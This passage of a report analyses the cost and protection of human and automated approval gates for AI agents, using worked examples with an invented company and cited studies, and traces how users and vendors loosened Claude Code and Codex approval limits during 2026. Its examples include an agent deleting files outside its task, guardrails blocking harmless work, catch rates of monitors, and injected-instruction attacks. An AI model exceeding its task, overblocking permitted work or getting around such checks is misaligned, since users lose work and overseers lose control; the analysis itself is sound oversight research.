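| Remedy | Average time to a human decision | Reviewing time per hour of operation |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 minutes | 57 minutes |
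| A second reviewer on the same queue | 1.3 minutes | 57 minutes, shared |
| A gate on 44% fewer actions | 7 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Review of a random half | 2 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Review in hourly batches | About 50 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Software decides 80% of requests | 7 minutes | 34 minutes |

A second reviewer cuts the delay most and leaves every action under human control. Together, the two spend no more time deciding than one did, but the company has to keep both available. They should share one queue so that neither sits idle while requests wait for the other. If the company later had 114 requests an hour and gave each reviewer a separate half, the average time would be 20 minutes again. With a shared queue, it would be about ten.

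Extra reviewers help only if they know enough to judge the requests. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 31% of respondents had seen their organisation assign more people or hours to reviewing, and 11% ranked this among the two most helpful measures. More respondents (41%) had seen code authors asked to check their own work before submitting it, and 27% put this in their top two. Fewer (18%) had seen very large changes blocked, but 11% put this in their top two. These are opinions about code review, and the measures' effects on the queue have not been tested. For an agent, the equivalent of a self-check would be software that screens each request before a person reads it and returns any that lacks a reason or a preview of its effects.

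Gating fewer actions saves waiting and human time, but less than one would expect from the number of prompts alone. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, screening removed 44% of the prompts, but each remaining one took about 50% longer. At the invented company, the same changes would leave 32 requests an hour and reduce the reviewer's capacity from 60 an hour to 40. The average request would then take about seven minutes, compared with two if the remaining decisions were as quick as before. The company also loses human protection on every action it stops gating, so it should start with actions it can easily reverse.

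Sampling, in which a person reviews only some requests and the rest go straight through, shortens the queue but catches fewer harmful requests. If reviewers refuse 60% of the harmful requests they see, reviewing a random half catches 30% of all harmful requests. It makes more sense to review every irreversible action and a random tenth of the others. If seven of the 57 requests an hour are irreversible, the reviewer has 12 to decide and answers each in a little over a minute on average.

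The random tenth also helps the company estimate how many harmful requests it is letting through. Of 2,000 lower-risk requests a week, the reviewer would see 200. If three of those were harmful, that would suggest about 30 in all, or more if the reviewer missed some. The reviewer can check this sample after the actions have run, so the agent doesn't have to wait.

Batching means collecting requests and deciding them together at set times. It saves time when related requests share a context that the reviewer would otherwise recall for each one. If recalling it takes 15 seconds of every one-minute decision and hourly batches remove almost all of that, the reviewer saves about 14 minutes an hour, but a request waits an average of half an hour for its batch and about 20 minutes more for its turn. Batching may therefore suit overnight record updates, but it would be a poor choice for an agent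 helping a customer. When more than 60 requests arrive an hour, though, batching can also shorten the delay, because it raises the reviewer's capacity from 60 requests an hour to nearly 80.

In Newman and colleagues' survey, 21% of respondents said they now group related reviews more than they used to, to switch context less often. Some tools group a task's approval requests into one prompt, which could bring some of the same benefit without fixed review times, but only if the agent can prepare several actions before any of them runs.

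Automated first review shortens the queue when the software decides requests itself, as it does in Claude Code's auto mode, and passes only uncertain ones to a person. If it decided 80% of the invented company's requests, about 11 an hour would remain. Even if these were harder and took three minutes each to review, answers would arrive in seven minutes on average, including the wait. The reviewer would not see any harmful requests that the software approved among the other 80%, so the company would also need to check a sample of those approvals.

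Any of these remedies can also increase the workload, as the AI reviewer may have done for open-source maintainers. If the invented company's staff responded to faster approvals by giving the agent twice as many tasks, the software would pass about 23 requests an hour to the reviewer, who could decide only 20. The queue would then grow again.

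## Weighing the cost against the harm prevented

An operator who knows how much useful work a limit blocks and how much harm it prevents still has to decide whether to adopt the limit and how strict to make it. Some choices are easy because one setting is better on both counts. For the others, the operator has to judge how much lost work to accept to avoid an incident.

### Drawing the trade-off curve

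To plot a trade-off curve of usefulness against harm, the operator varies one setting of a limit, such as the risk score above which a software gate refuses an action, and measures acceptable successes and harm at each value. AI control evaluations, which test restrictions on models that might be trying to cause harm, also score both safety and task success.

Suppose the invented company tests three settings of a software gate, along with human approval of every action. It measures harm by planting 100 harmful requests and counting how many get through:

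| Option | Acceptable successes a week | Harmful requests let through, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 140 | 100 |
| Software gate, loose | 139 | 45 |
| Software gate, medium | 136 | 20 |
| Software gate, strict | 122 | 12 |
| Human approval | 136 | 45 |

The company can rule out human approval of every action because the loose software gate lets through the same number of harmful requests and completes three more tasks, while the medium gate completes the same number of tasks as human approval and lets through 25 fewer harmful requests. Comparing human approval with the strict gate would not show which is better, because the strict gate is safer but completes 14 fewer tasks.

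The remaining choice is how strict to make the controls. Moving from loose to medium loses three successes and stops 25 more harmful requests. Moving from medium to strict loses another 14 successes and stops only eight more harmful requests.

The options that remain are called Pareto-optimal, which means no other option is better on one count without being worse on another. Khouzani, Malacaria and colleagues, in *Efficient Numerical Frameworks for Multi-Objective Cyber Security Planning*, recommend finding these options before deciding how to weigh security against cost. Even a company that cares most about security may accept slightly less protection once it sees that this would cost much less.

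*DreamGuard* shows how much this step can remove. *DreamGuard* (2026) compares seven guardrails for AI agents on the same 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases. Its percentages correspond to these counts:

| Guardrail | Unsafe cases handled safely, of 48 | Harmless tasks completed, of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 49 |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 15 | 47 |
| SafePred | 20 | 35 |
| GuardAgent | 24 | 40 |
| PolicyGuard | 24 | 42 |
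| TRACES | 27 | 47 |
| TS-Guard | 32 | 47 |
| DreamGuard | 35 | 47 |

Four guardrails each completed 47 tasks, and DreamGuard was the safest of them. Its lead over TS-Guard was only three cases, which could easily be chance, and DreamGuard's developers ran the test. So although only DreamGuard and no guardrail are worth considering on the raw results, TS-Guard remains a reasonable option, and an operator can choose between the two guardrails on price or speed. SafePred is easier to reject because it completed 12 fewer tasks than TS-Guard and was less safe.

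The trade-off between usefulness and harm prevented may differ from one kind of work to another. With the guardrail in *StepGuard* (2026), an agent completed 90.7% of tasks on one benchmark, and only 1.2% of attacks succeeded. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the same guardrail cut the score for malicious behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but task completion also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%. None of the guardrails tested on that second benchmark had a clearly favourable trade-off.

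Controls can sometimes prevent harm without making an agent less useful. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), between 20% and 78% of runs without a gate broke requirements that fixed rules could enforce. Enforcing the rules prevented all of these violations, and task success was higher on every benchmark, though several of the increases may be due to chance.

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, found a much steeper trade-off when they added controls one level at a time. They made 45 runs at each of five levels, with simulated tools and planted errors. Without controls, 16 of the 45 runs succeeded. Checking the format of requests and restricting which tools were available changed neither success nor safety. Adding budgets and limits on what each call could do blocked 60% of the unsafe calls, but only six runs succeeded. Also requiring approvals and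 removing secrets from outputs raised the share blocked to 68% and reduced the successes to three, though chance could explain both differences.

The calls came from recorded scripts rather than a language model. A script can't look for another way to finish a task after a refusal, so an AI agent would probably lose fewer tasks. The test is evidence that a trade-off curve can be steep, but weaker evidence of how steep it would be for an agent.

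### The break-even rule

To choose between the remaining options, an operator can put a price on the harm. A limit pays for itself when

p × c × L > C,

where p is the probability of an incident in a given period without the limit, c is the catch rate, L is the loss from one incident and C is the usefulness cost over the same period. Schneier (2008), in *Security ROI*, gives the example of a shop with a 10% chance each year of a robbery that would cost $10,000. The expected loss is $1,000 a year, so a measure that prevents 40% of robberies is worth up to $400 a year.

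Suppose the invented company's tasks are worth $50 each and a human approval gate costs it $1,400 a week. That consists of $200 for four lost successes, $680 for 17 hours of staff time, $500 for 100 hours of delay and $20 of extra spending. The company fears an incident that would cost $140,000. Since $1,400 is 1% of $140,000, the gate has to reduce the weekly risk by one percentage point to break even. How high the risk must be to begin with depends on the catch rate:

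| Catch rate | Weekly risk at break-even | Average time between incidents without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 100 weeks |
| 89% | 1.1% | 89 weeks |
| 13.6% | 7.4% | 14 weeks |

The lower two catch rates come from the classifier and the human testers in Anthropic's study. At the testers' rate, the gate would be worth its cost only if the company expected almost four such incidents a year. A classifier would also need much less staff time. If it cost $200 a week, it would break even at a weekly risk of about 0.16%.

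The rule compares a gate only with having no gate, but the company could also stop using the agent for this work. The agent's 140 acceptable successes are worth $7,000 a week, or $6,740 after the $260 the company spends on the model. At a weekly risk above 4.8%, the expected loss without a gate exceeds $6,740, so the company would do better to switch the agent off than run it without a gate. A $1,400 gate with a 13.6% catch rate is never the best choice, because it breaks even only at risks where switching the agent off is better. At the same price, a gate with an 89% catch rate is the best choice at any weekly risk between 1.1% and about 35%.

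A weak gate can still be worthwhile if it covers fewer actions. Suppose 50 of the company's 1,000 weekly requests are irreversible and carry nearly all the risk, and human approval of those 50 costs $100 a week. At a catch rate of 13.6%, this gate would break even at a weekly risk of about 0.5%.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a formula for how much to review. If an agent takes a share a of its actions without review, the expected cost per action is

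T(a) = r × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa),

where r is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how much errors spread when earlier actions also went unreviewed. If errors don't spread, the operator should review everything when h is greater than r and nothing when it is smaller. With β at 1.5, the best policy is to review about 22% of actions when h is 0.3 times r, and about 92% when it is 0.8 times r.

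However, the formula assumes that a review always prevents the harm. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) makes a similar assumption in its cost formula, which penalizes errors in decisions the agent makes alone but not in decisions it passes to a person. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of harmful actions and errors don't spread, reviewing an action is worthwhile only when h is more than seven times r.

### Rare and very large losses

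The break-even rule depends on an accurate estimate of p, and a short trial provides little evidence about rare incidents. At a weekly risk of 1.1%, the invented company has an 87% chance of seeing no incident in 12 weeks even without a gate. Twelve weeks without an incident are also compatible with a weekly risk as high as 22%. To show with 95% confidence that the risk was below 1.1%, the company would need about five years without an incident, and it would probably have changed its model several times by then.

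Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the decision. Schneier imagines an embarrassing security failure that would cost $20 million and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, which justifies spending $2,000 a year to prevent it. The justified spending halves if the finance director puts the loss at $10 million, and rises tenfold if a vendor finds an analysis that puts the odds at one in 1,000. For an explosion at a chemical plant, plausible guesses justify anything from $10 to $100,000 a year. Schneier recommends treating such results as a general guide and distrusting calculations from anyone with something to sell.

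An operator can improve the estimate by counting events that could lead to an incident and that happen more often than incidents do. Suppose the invented company's agent tries to delete files outside its task twice in four weeks, and tests on a copy of the company's systems show that one such deletion in 50 would destroy data that has no backup. The weekly risk of such a loss is then about 1%. This figure is still rough, but the company can check both the number of attempts and the share that would destroy data. It can't use this method to estimate the risk of a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

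Even with a perfect estimate of p, expected loss doesn't show whether a company could survive a very large loss. A 1% weekly risk of losing $140,000 and a 0.01% weekly risk of losing $14 million have the same expected loss, $1,400 a week. If the invented company has $2 million in reserves, it can recover from the smaller loss but not from the larger one. Khouzani and colleagues use expected losses because they assume the decision-maker is indifferent between such risks, an assumption that few small companies meet.

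The company could instead set the largest loss it will risk, rule out any option that could exceed it, and choose the most useful of the rest. An operator can also limit the probability of harm, as Zhao and colleagues did when they capped harmful runs at 25%. These rules avoid putting a price on a disaster, but someone still has to choose the limits.

A company also can't rely on learning from mistakes when the losses are irreversible. If an agent sends a wrong invoice, the company can correct it and add an approval gate the next day, so starting with a loose limit does little harm. But if the agent destroys the only copy of the customer records, adding a gate afterwards won't recover them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises companies to match human intervention to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action.

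Setting L to the operator's own loss can also understate the harm. If an agent leaks customers' medical details, much of the harm falls on the customers, and the operator might pay for only part of it. A limit can then be worthwhile when everyone affected is counted, even if it costs the operator more than it saves them.

### Why the costs of several limits don't add up

Suppose the invented company measures two limits separately. A $2 spending cap loses 12 acceptable successes a week, and a stopping gate loses ten. Eight of the lost tasks are the same in both tests, because long tasks are both more expensive and more likely to contain a false block. Together the limits therefore lose 14 successes a week, rather than the 22 found by adding the two results. If the cap is already in place, adding the gate loses two more.

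Two controls can also lose more successes together than the sum of their separate losses. Suppose a retry gate on its own loses only two successes because the agent usually finds another way to finish the task. These workarounds use more tokens, which pushes five more tasks over the limit when there is also a $2 cap. The cap and the retry gate then lose 19 successes together, while adding up the losses from separate tests would give 14.

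To find the combined cost, the company has to run the same tasks with neither limit, with each limit alone and with both. Sigdel and Baral added approvals only after budgets were in place, so their design can't separate the two effects. The drop from six successes to three doesn't show how much approvals would reduce successes without budgets.

The protection from several limits isn't additive either. If one of Schneier's measures halves the risk of robbery from 10% to 5%, a second that halves the remaining risk prevents only another 2.5 percentage points, so it is worth $250 a year rather than the $500 it would be worth alone.

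That calculation assumes the two measures fail independently, which is one of three ways of combining controls that Khouzani and colleagues describe. If two controls have catch rates of 60% and 50%, they would together catch 80% under this assumption. Adding the rates gives 110%, capped at 100%, which is rarely realistic. The most cautious method counts only the better control and gives 60%, because whatever gets past that control may also get past the other.

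Anthropic's study fits the cautious method better. The classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands. The testers would have refused about 16 of them if their refusals had been independent of the classifier's, but they refused only six. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

Attackers can weaken the combined protection further by moving to whatever the limits don't cover. In Khouzani and colleagues' simulations, security plans designed for a fixed pattern of attacks could do very badly when attackers adapted, even with a fairly large budget. Plans designed for attackers who adapt also held up reasonably well against a fixed pattern. An operator that expects attacks should therefore also test each limit with planted requests that try to get around it.

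### When a large cost is worth accepting

The best argument for accepting a large loss of usefulness is that the alternative may be no agent at all. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), ruling out catastrophic failures makes an agent more useful because nobody could responsibly deploy it otherwise. The restricted agent should then be compared with having no agent, rather than with an unrestricted agent in a test. If the invented company would never let an ungated agent make payments, a gated agent that completes 60 of 100 payment tasks adds 60 completed tasks, even though it might have completed 90 without the gate in a sandbox.

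The loss of usefulness can also be small. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* cites CaMeL, a defence that controls where an agent's data can go. An agent completed 77% of tasks on a benchmark with CaMeL, compared with 84% without it, but CaMeL ruled out a whole class of data leaks. That guarantee may well be worth losing seven percentage points, but most gates don't offer one. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, points out that Anthropic's classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. If the risk of an incident without the classifier were 1% a week, the risk with it would still be almost 6% a year.

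The opposing argument is that people abandon limits that make an agent less useful, and those limits then prevent no harm. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the coding agent by default asks for permission before every command and file change, and some developers turn these checks off altogether. Anthropic later reported that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them.

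If harmful actions are spread evenly over the agent's work, the share a gate catches overall is its catch rate while on multiplied by the share of work it covers. Suppose a strict gate catches 90% of harmful actions while on, but staff turn it off for 40% of their work, so it catches 54% overall. A looser gate that catches 70% and stays on for 95% of the work catches about 67% overall. The strict gate is safer only if it stays on for at least 74% of the work.

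A stricter gate can lead to a worse outcome even if nobody turns it off. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two gates for the same coding agent and finds that the one that sends more requests to a person has the worse outcome, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. This result comes from applying a model of reviewer fatigue to recorded actions, not from observing real reviewers.

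The 25% figure doesn't prove that approval requests make people take more risks. Some of those sessions may have run in a sandbox, where an approval gate adds little. A company can also prevent staff from changing the setting, although they might then use a different agent or stop using agents for that work. Both arguments are compatible with a strict gate on a few irreversible actions. Such a gate prevents the losses that matter most and interrupts people so rarely that they have little reason to turn it off. The case for a strict gate on every action is much weaker.

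### What a report should state

Someone who reads the results has to be able to tell what the operator compared and whether the figures apply elsewhere. A report on the invented company's medium gate might include the following:

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The same agent with the same tools and no gate: 140 acceptable successes |
| Tasks | All 200 tasks from one ordinary week, run on a copy of the company's systems |
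| Model | Exact name and version, and the date of the test |
| Setting | Threshold for refusal, two retries allowed, agent not told about the gate |
| Uncertainty | Four fewer successes (95% interval: 12 fewer to four more) |
| Human time | Two hours a week answering the agent's questions |
| Harm measure | 20 of 100 planted harmful requests let through (95% interval: 13 to 29) |

Leaving out any of these can hide a large loss of usefulness. In *AgentGuard* (2026), guardrails raised the average cost of a run by only 2.5%, from 15.8 to 16.2 cents. But three reviewers examined 300 runs and found 55 (18%) in which the guardrails had stopped the agent from finishing harmless work. A report that gave only spending would have missed these failures.

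Human time is easy to omit because success rates don't include it. Olieslagers and colleagues tested a consumer assistant and counted how often the simulated user had to answer a question. On the trust tasks, adding guardrails raised this from 0.77 to 0.82 replies per run. The base models needed only 0.23 to 0.50, so most of the extra demand on the user came from the rest of the product.

The report should describe the harm measure in as much detail as the success rate. "68% of unsafe calls blocked" could mean that a gate stopped many trivial errors but missed the one serious deletion. The report should say what counted as harm, how serious it was and who would have suffered it. If the operator used the break-even rule, the report should also give the operator's values for p and L so that readers can substitute their own.

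The operator should write down its harm measure and its rule for approving a limit before it sees the results. Zhao and colleagues warn that the operator could otherwise choose a definition of loss or a margin of error that favours approval. If the invented company decided only after the test that losing four successes was acceptable, readers couldn't tell whether it would also have accepted losing ten.

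## Tracking how limits are loosened over time

Operators and their staff keep changing an agent's limits after testing them, often one small exception at a time, and a few months later the agent may be working under much looser limits than the ones tested. Loosening means any change that lets more actions run without the check that used to apply to them. It can be sensible, for instance when a new model makes fewer mistakes, but an operator can judge that only if it notices the change and knows whether harm rose or fell afterwards.

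### Keeping a dated record

The basic tool is a list of every limit and every exception, with the date of each change, the person who made it, the reason, and the versions of the model and the agent's software at the time. Alongside the list, the operator tracks the share of actions that a person reviews, the time per review, and the number of harmful actions per 1,000. The invented company's figures for an average week might develop like this:

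| | January | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 | 250 | 300 |
| Actions | 8,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Actions a person reviewed | 1,000 | 900 | 600 |
| Share reviewed | 12.5% | 9% | 5% |
| Time per review | 60 seconds | 35 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Exceptions in force | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| Harmful actions per 1,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each step may have looked reasonable to the people who took it. A team leader lets the agent update customer records without asking, a colleague copies the permission, and reviewers who have seen hundreds of harmless requests read the next one faster. Together, these steps cut review time from about two hours per 1,000 actions to about 12 minutes, although nobody at the company decided to cut it that much. The harm rate didn't change, but the agent now does more work, so harmful actions rose from 12 a week to 18.

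The harm figures have to come from checking a random sample of all actions afterwards. If the company counted only the harmful actions that reviewers caught, harm would seem to fall as reviewers looked at less. Even a random sample is slow to show a rise in harm, because the company would have to check about 16,000 actions in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 1.5 to 3 harmful actions per 1,000. The share of actions reviewed and the time spent on each review can reveal a change within weeks.

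If software takes over some of the reviewing, the record should show human and automated review separately. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's internal use of Codex with 10,000 actions, of which 720 would take the agent outside its sandbox. Manual approval would interrupt the user for all 720, while OpenAI's automated reviewer interrupts the user for three. Either way, 7.2% of actions get some review, but the share that a person decides falls to 0.03%.

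OpenAI also tracks how often Codex asks to leave the sandbox, how many requests the reviewer approves and rejects, the delay this adds, how often users override a decision, and which commands the reviewer flags most. These figures would show whether the reviewer was becoming more lenient. They don't measure harm, which OpenAI looks for separately by having people and AI systems attack the reviewer.

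People can also loosen the written instructions of an automated reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, individual users can replace the reviewer's policy with their own, although a company's requirements take precedence. An operator should keep dated copies of the reviewer's instructions.

A limit on the list may also not be in force. Anthropic's *Changelog* for Claude Code describes a fault, fixed in version 2.1.251, that kept running sessions in auto mode after an administrator had switched it off. In auto mode, a classifier approves the agent's actions. An operator's list would have shown the mode as off while some agents were still using it. Soon after each change, operators could plant a harmless test action that the limit should stop, which would expose a gap like this.

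### How users loosen approval gates

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use Claude Code, provides the most detailed evidence on how users loosen limits. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Anthropic takes the gradual increase as a sign of growing trust, but notes that the default at the time required users to approve each action, so some may have been adjusting the product to what they already wanted. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may also have been more willing to skip approvals from the start. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would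 separate changes in behaviour from differences between users.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic concludes that these users have moved from approving actions to watching the agent and stepping in, and haven't necessarily given up oversight. That is plausible, though experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more help.

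Interruptions are a weak substitute for approval where one action can do serious damage, because the user has to notice the problem in time. Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with danger. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 of them, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was specifically about a harmful action.

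On Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build agents, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when there was none. About 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, if the invented company required approval only for irreversible actions, its reviewers would get 64 requests a week out of 8,000 actions. The company could remove most of its approval prompts and still have a person review all 64.

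Users don't usually loosen approval gates this selectively. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts a general-purpose programming tool, such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

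The number of rules is therefore a poor measure of how loose a gate has become. One rule that allows Python loosens the gate more than 20 rules that each allow a single harmless command. OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizeable minority allowed all commands beginning with "python", and that one settings file always allowed a command that starts a second Codex session without approvals.

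A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in the June data began in the mode that bypasses prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The June figure of 25% covers all sessions, many of them by newcomers, while the February figure of 40% covers very experienced users, so the two don't show a decline. Anthropic says Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February alone, and so many new users can keep an average steady while every individual user becomes more permissive. An operator that is adding staff should therefore track loosening by how long each person has used the agent.

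### From an option to the default

Anthropic itself changed the starting point for users who had never touched their settings:

| Date | Setting in Anthropic's products |
|---|---|
| Before March 2026 | Claude Code asks before each file change and shell command |
| March 2026 | Auto mode becomes available on Team plans, if an administrator approves it |
| 14 August 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans |
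| Late October 2026 | Auto mode starts to become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans |
| By November 2026 | Claude Code starts in auto mode on every plan, from version 2.1.283 |

The March conditions come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). The last row comes from Anthropic's documentation and covers interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. In about eight months, the feature went from needing an administrator's permission to being on unless an administrator switches it off.

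To justify the August change, Anthropic cited its users' high approval rate and said the classifier had outperformed human testers. It also argued that auto mode makes newer models more practical for large tasks and increases output. In its October announcement, Anthropic added that it had tested auto mode internally and with outside attackers before extending it.

Whether the new default loosens a gate depends on what the user did before. It reduces human review for someone who read every prompt carefully. But auto mode suspends the broad rules that let any Python command through, so if a user had such a rule, a classifier now checks commands that used to run unchecked. The new default is stricter for that user until they switch to another mode and the old rule applies again.

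Jeroen Vonk, a developer who had himself chosen auto mode by June, notes in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the change also reached people who had made no decision. In *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (2026), another developer, Kunal Ganglani, warns that teams that update the software may have less oversight than they think. Neither measured how many teams the change surprised. Anthropic did not change defaults that users or administrators had pinned, and it promised to notify Enterprise administrators before changing theirs. An operator can guard against surprises by pinning its own default and checking its limits after every update.

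Changing the default also tests safety better than users' own choices do, because it moves many people to a new mode at once. On 14 August, the default changed on Pro, Max and Team plans but not yet on Enterprise plans. Anthropic could compare the change in harm per action on the first three plans with the change on Enterprise plans over the same weeks. This comparison assumes that harm per action would have followed the same trend on all the plans without the new default, though it could have started at different levels.

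### Why people loosen limits

People may loosen a limit because the agent has improved, because reviewers are overloaded, or because rivals and output targets have raised the price of caution. Only an improved agent is a safety reason for a looser limit. If reviewers are overloaded, the operator may do better to hire another one, and if an output target is responsible, the same pressure will bear on whatever limit comes next. A dated record can help to tell these causes apart, because each should leave a different pattern:

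| Cause | What the record should show |
|---|---|
| The agent improved | The agent attempts fewer harmful actions before the limit changes, and changes cluster after new models |
| Reviewers were overloaded | Queues grow and reviews get shorter before the limit changes, mainly in the busiest teams |
| Rivals or targets raised the price of caution | Limits change soon after a new target or a rival's release, even where reviewers have time and the agent is no safer |

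There is some evidence of improvement. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic argues that models can handle more independence than people give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 completes half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the longest turns in Claude Code last about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not comparable, because METR's measures how long a person would need, not how long the agent runs. At a 50% success rate, people would also still need to check the agent's work.

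Between October 2025 and January 2026, turns at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Better models can't be the whole explanation, because turn length rose smoothly when it should have jumped with each release. Users may also come to trust an agent that hasn't improved, since even a serious risk can go months without causing an incident.

Accounts of people loosening limits are mostly consistent with overload from approval prompts. Trębacz and colleagues say that frustration with prompts leads users to turn off all checks, write rules that are too broad, or approve commands they don't understand. An engineer at Nuro told Vorwerck that before auto mode existed, he had started building his own version, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. Engineers hated watching for prompts, but the company considered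 skipping them altogether too dangerous. At Garner Health, staff had been maintaining lists of approved commands by hand.

Anthropic chose these customers to illustrate its product, so they probably overrepresent people who are happy with the change. Their complaints about prompts are still useful evidence of motive, but they can't show how common each motive is.

Overload and output targets often occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review of code became less common after management set a goal of doubling output, but the volume per reviewer also doubled. A company could separate the two effects by giving an extra reviewer to a random half of its teams. Overload is part of the cause if those teams then add fewer exceptions than the others, while the target is a more likely explanation if both halves loosen their limits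 equally fast. The company could also keep the old model in a few teams for a month after an upgrade and check whether those teams loosen their limits too.

### Drift and racing

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how ordinary pressures can move an organisation towards an accident. He pictured work as taking place inside three boundaries, beyond which the organisation loses too much money, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work is no longer safe. People constantly make small changes to how they work. Managers push them away from financial failure and they themselves look for less effort, so the changes that survive tend to bring the work closer to the safety boundary.

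People can see the costs and feel the workload, but they usually can't see how close they are to the safety boundary. Having several layers of protection makes this worse, because breaking one layer has no visible effect while the others hold. At the invented company, a reviewer may skim requests because a software gate has already checked them, while an engineer relaxes the gate because a person reviews everything afterwards.

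Rasmussen drew on disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. Such cases can show how drift leads to an accident, but not how many organisations under the same pressure avoided one. His account also includes pressure from both cost and workload, so evidence of drift alone isn't enough to tell which is responsible. His account fits the spread of allow-rules well, since thousands of users each added one for convenience. The change of default fits less well because Anthropic made that decision openly, on a fixed date and after tests.

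*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, gives a closer model of deliberate decisions under competition. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, which is the probability of avoiding a disaster if that team wins. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

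Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by d and chooses safety level s. The other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, which would give it a payoff of about s − d. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s × (1 − e), where e is how much it minds losing. It has no reason to overtake as long as s − d is no greater than s × (1 − e), so the highest safety level the leader can afford is

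s = d / e,

up to a maximum of 1. With e at 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.4, and if the lead shrinks to 0.1, the safety level falls to 0.2. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also find that more teams, and more knowledge of one another's capabilities, can increase the danger.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. As in the model, the amount of caution depends on the size of the lead. But the commitment concerned the development of new models, so this example doesn't show that competition changed what agents may do without approval.

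The model also fits the market for agents only loosely. It has one winner and a disaster that ruins everyone. But several vendors can sell coding agents at once, and a deleted database mostly hurts the customer whose agent deleted it. Customers can also tighten the vendor's default limits or switch to a rival after an incident. These differences give vendors more reason for caution than the teams in the model, if customers can tell which product is safer.

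### Evidence of competition over agent limits

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI names a rival's product as a reason for reducing approvals, but a company has little to gain from announcing that it relaxed a check to keep up with a competitor, so this silence is weak evidence either way. Both mention output, which is compatible with competitive pressure. Trębacz and colleagues complain that a team of agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for permission to open a web page. SiliconANGLE (2026) presented auto mode as part of Anthropic's race with OpenAI, but that was the reporter's interpretation.

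Anthropic released auto mode in late March 2026, and OpenAI released its automated reviewer about a month later. OpenAI may have been responding to Anthropic, or both may have been responding to the same user complaints. A month is a short time to build and test such a product, so OpenAI had probably started before Anthropic's release.

Codex and Claude Code never had identical defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex asks before it edits files outside the user's workspace or runs commands that need network access. It could already work without asking inside those bounds, while Claude Code's old default required approval for every file change. Anthropic therefore had the more intrusive product, which would have given it a competitive reason to change. Showing that this reason mattered would require internal documents or a record of customers who left because of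 the prompts.

Competition can also reward safety. When Anthropic announced the new default, it published an evaluation it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, in which attackers hid instructions in material that the agents read. Three Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 attempts, and none succeeded, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automated reviewer. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models with no approval checks, so nearly all of Claude's advantage came from the models rather than auto mode. An operator could reasonably take this as evidence that newer models resist hidden instructions better, but it doesn't justify relaxing limits on other kinds of mistake, such as deleting the wrong files.

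The public evidence therefore points more to overloaded reviewers than to competition between companies as a direct cause of looser agent limits. Competition may still contribute indirectly by pushing companies to set output targets that overload their reviewers.

### Tightening after incidents

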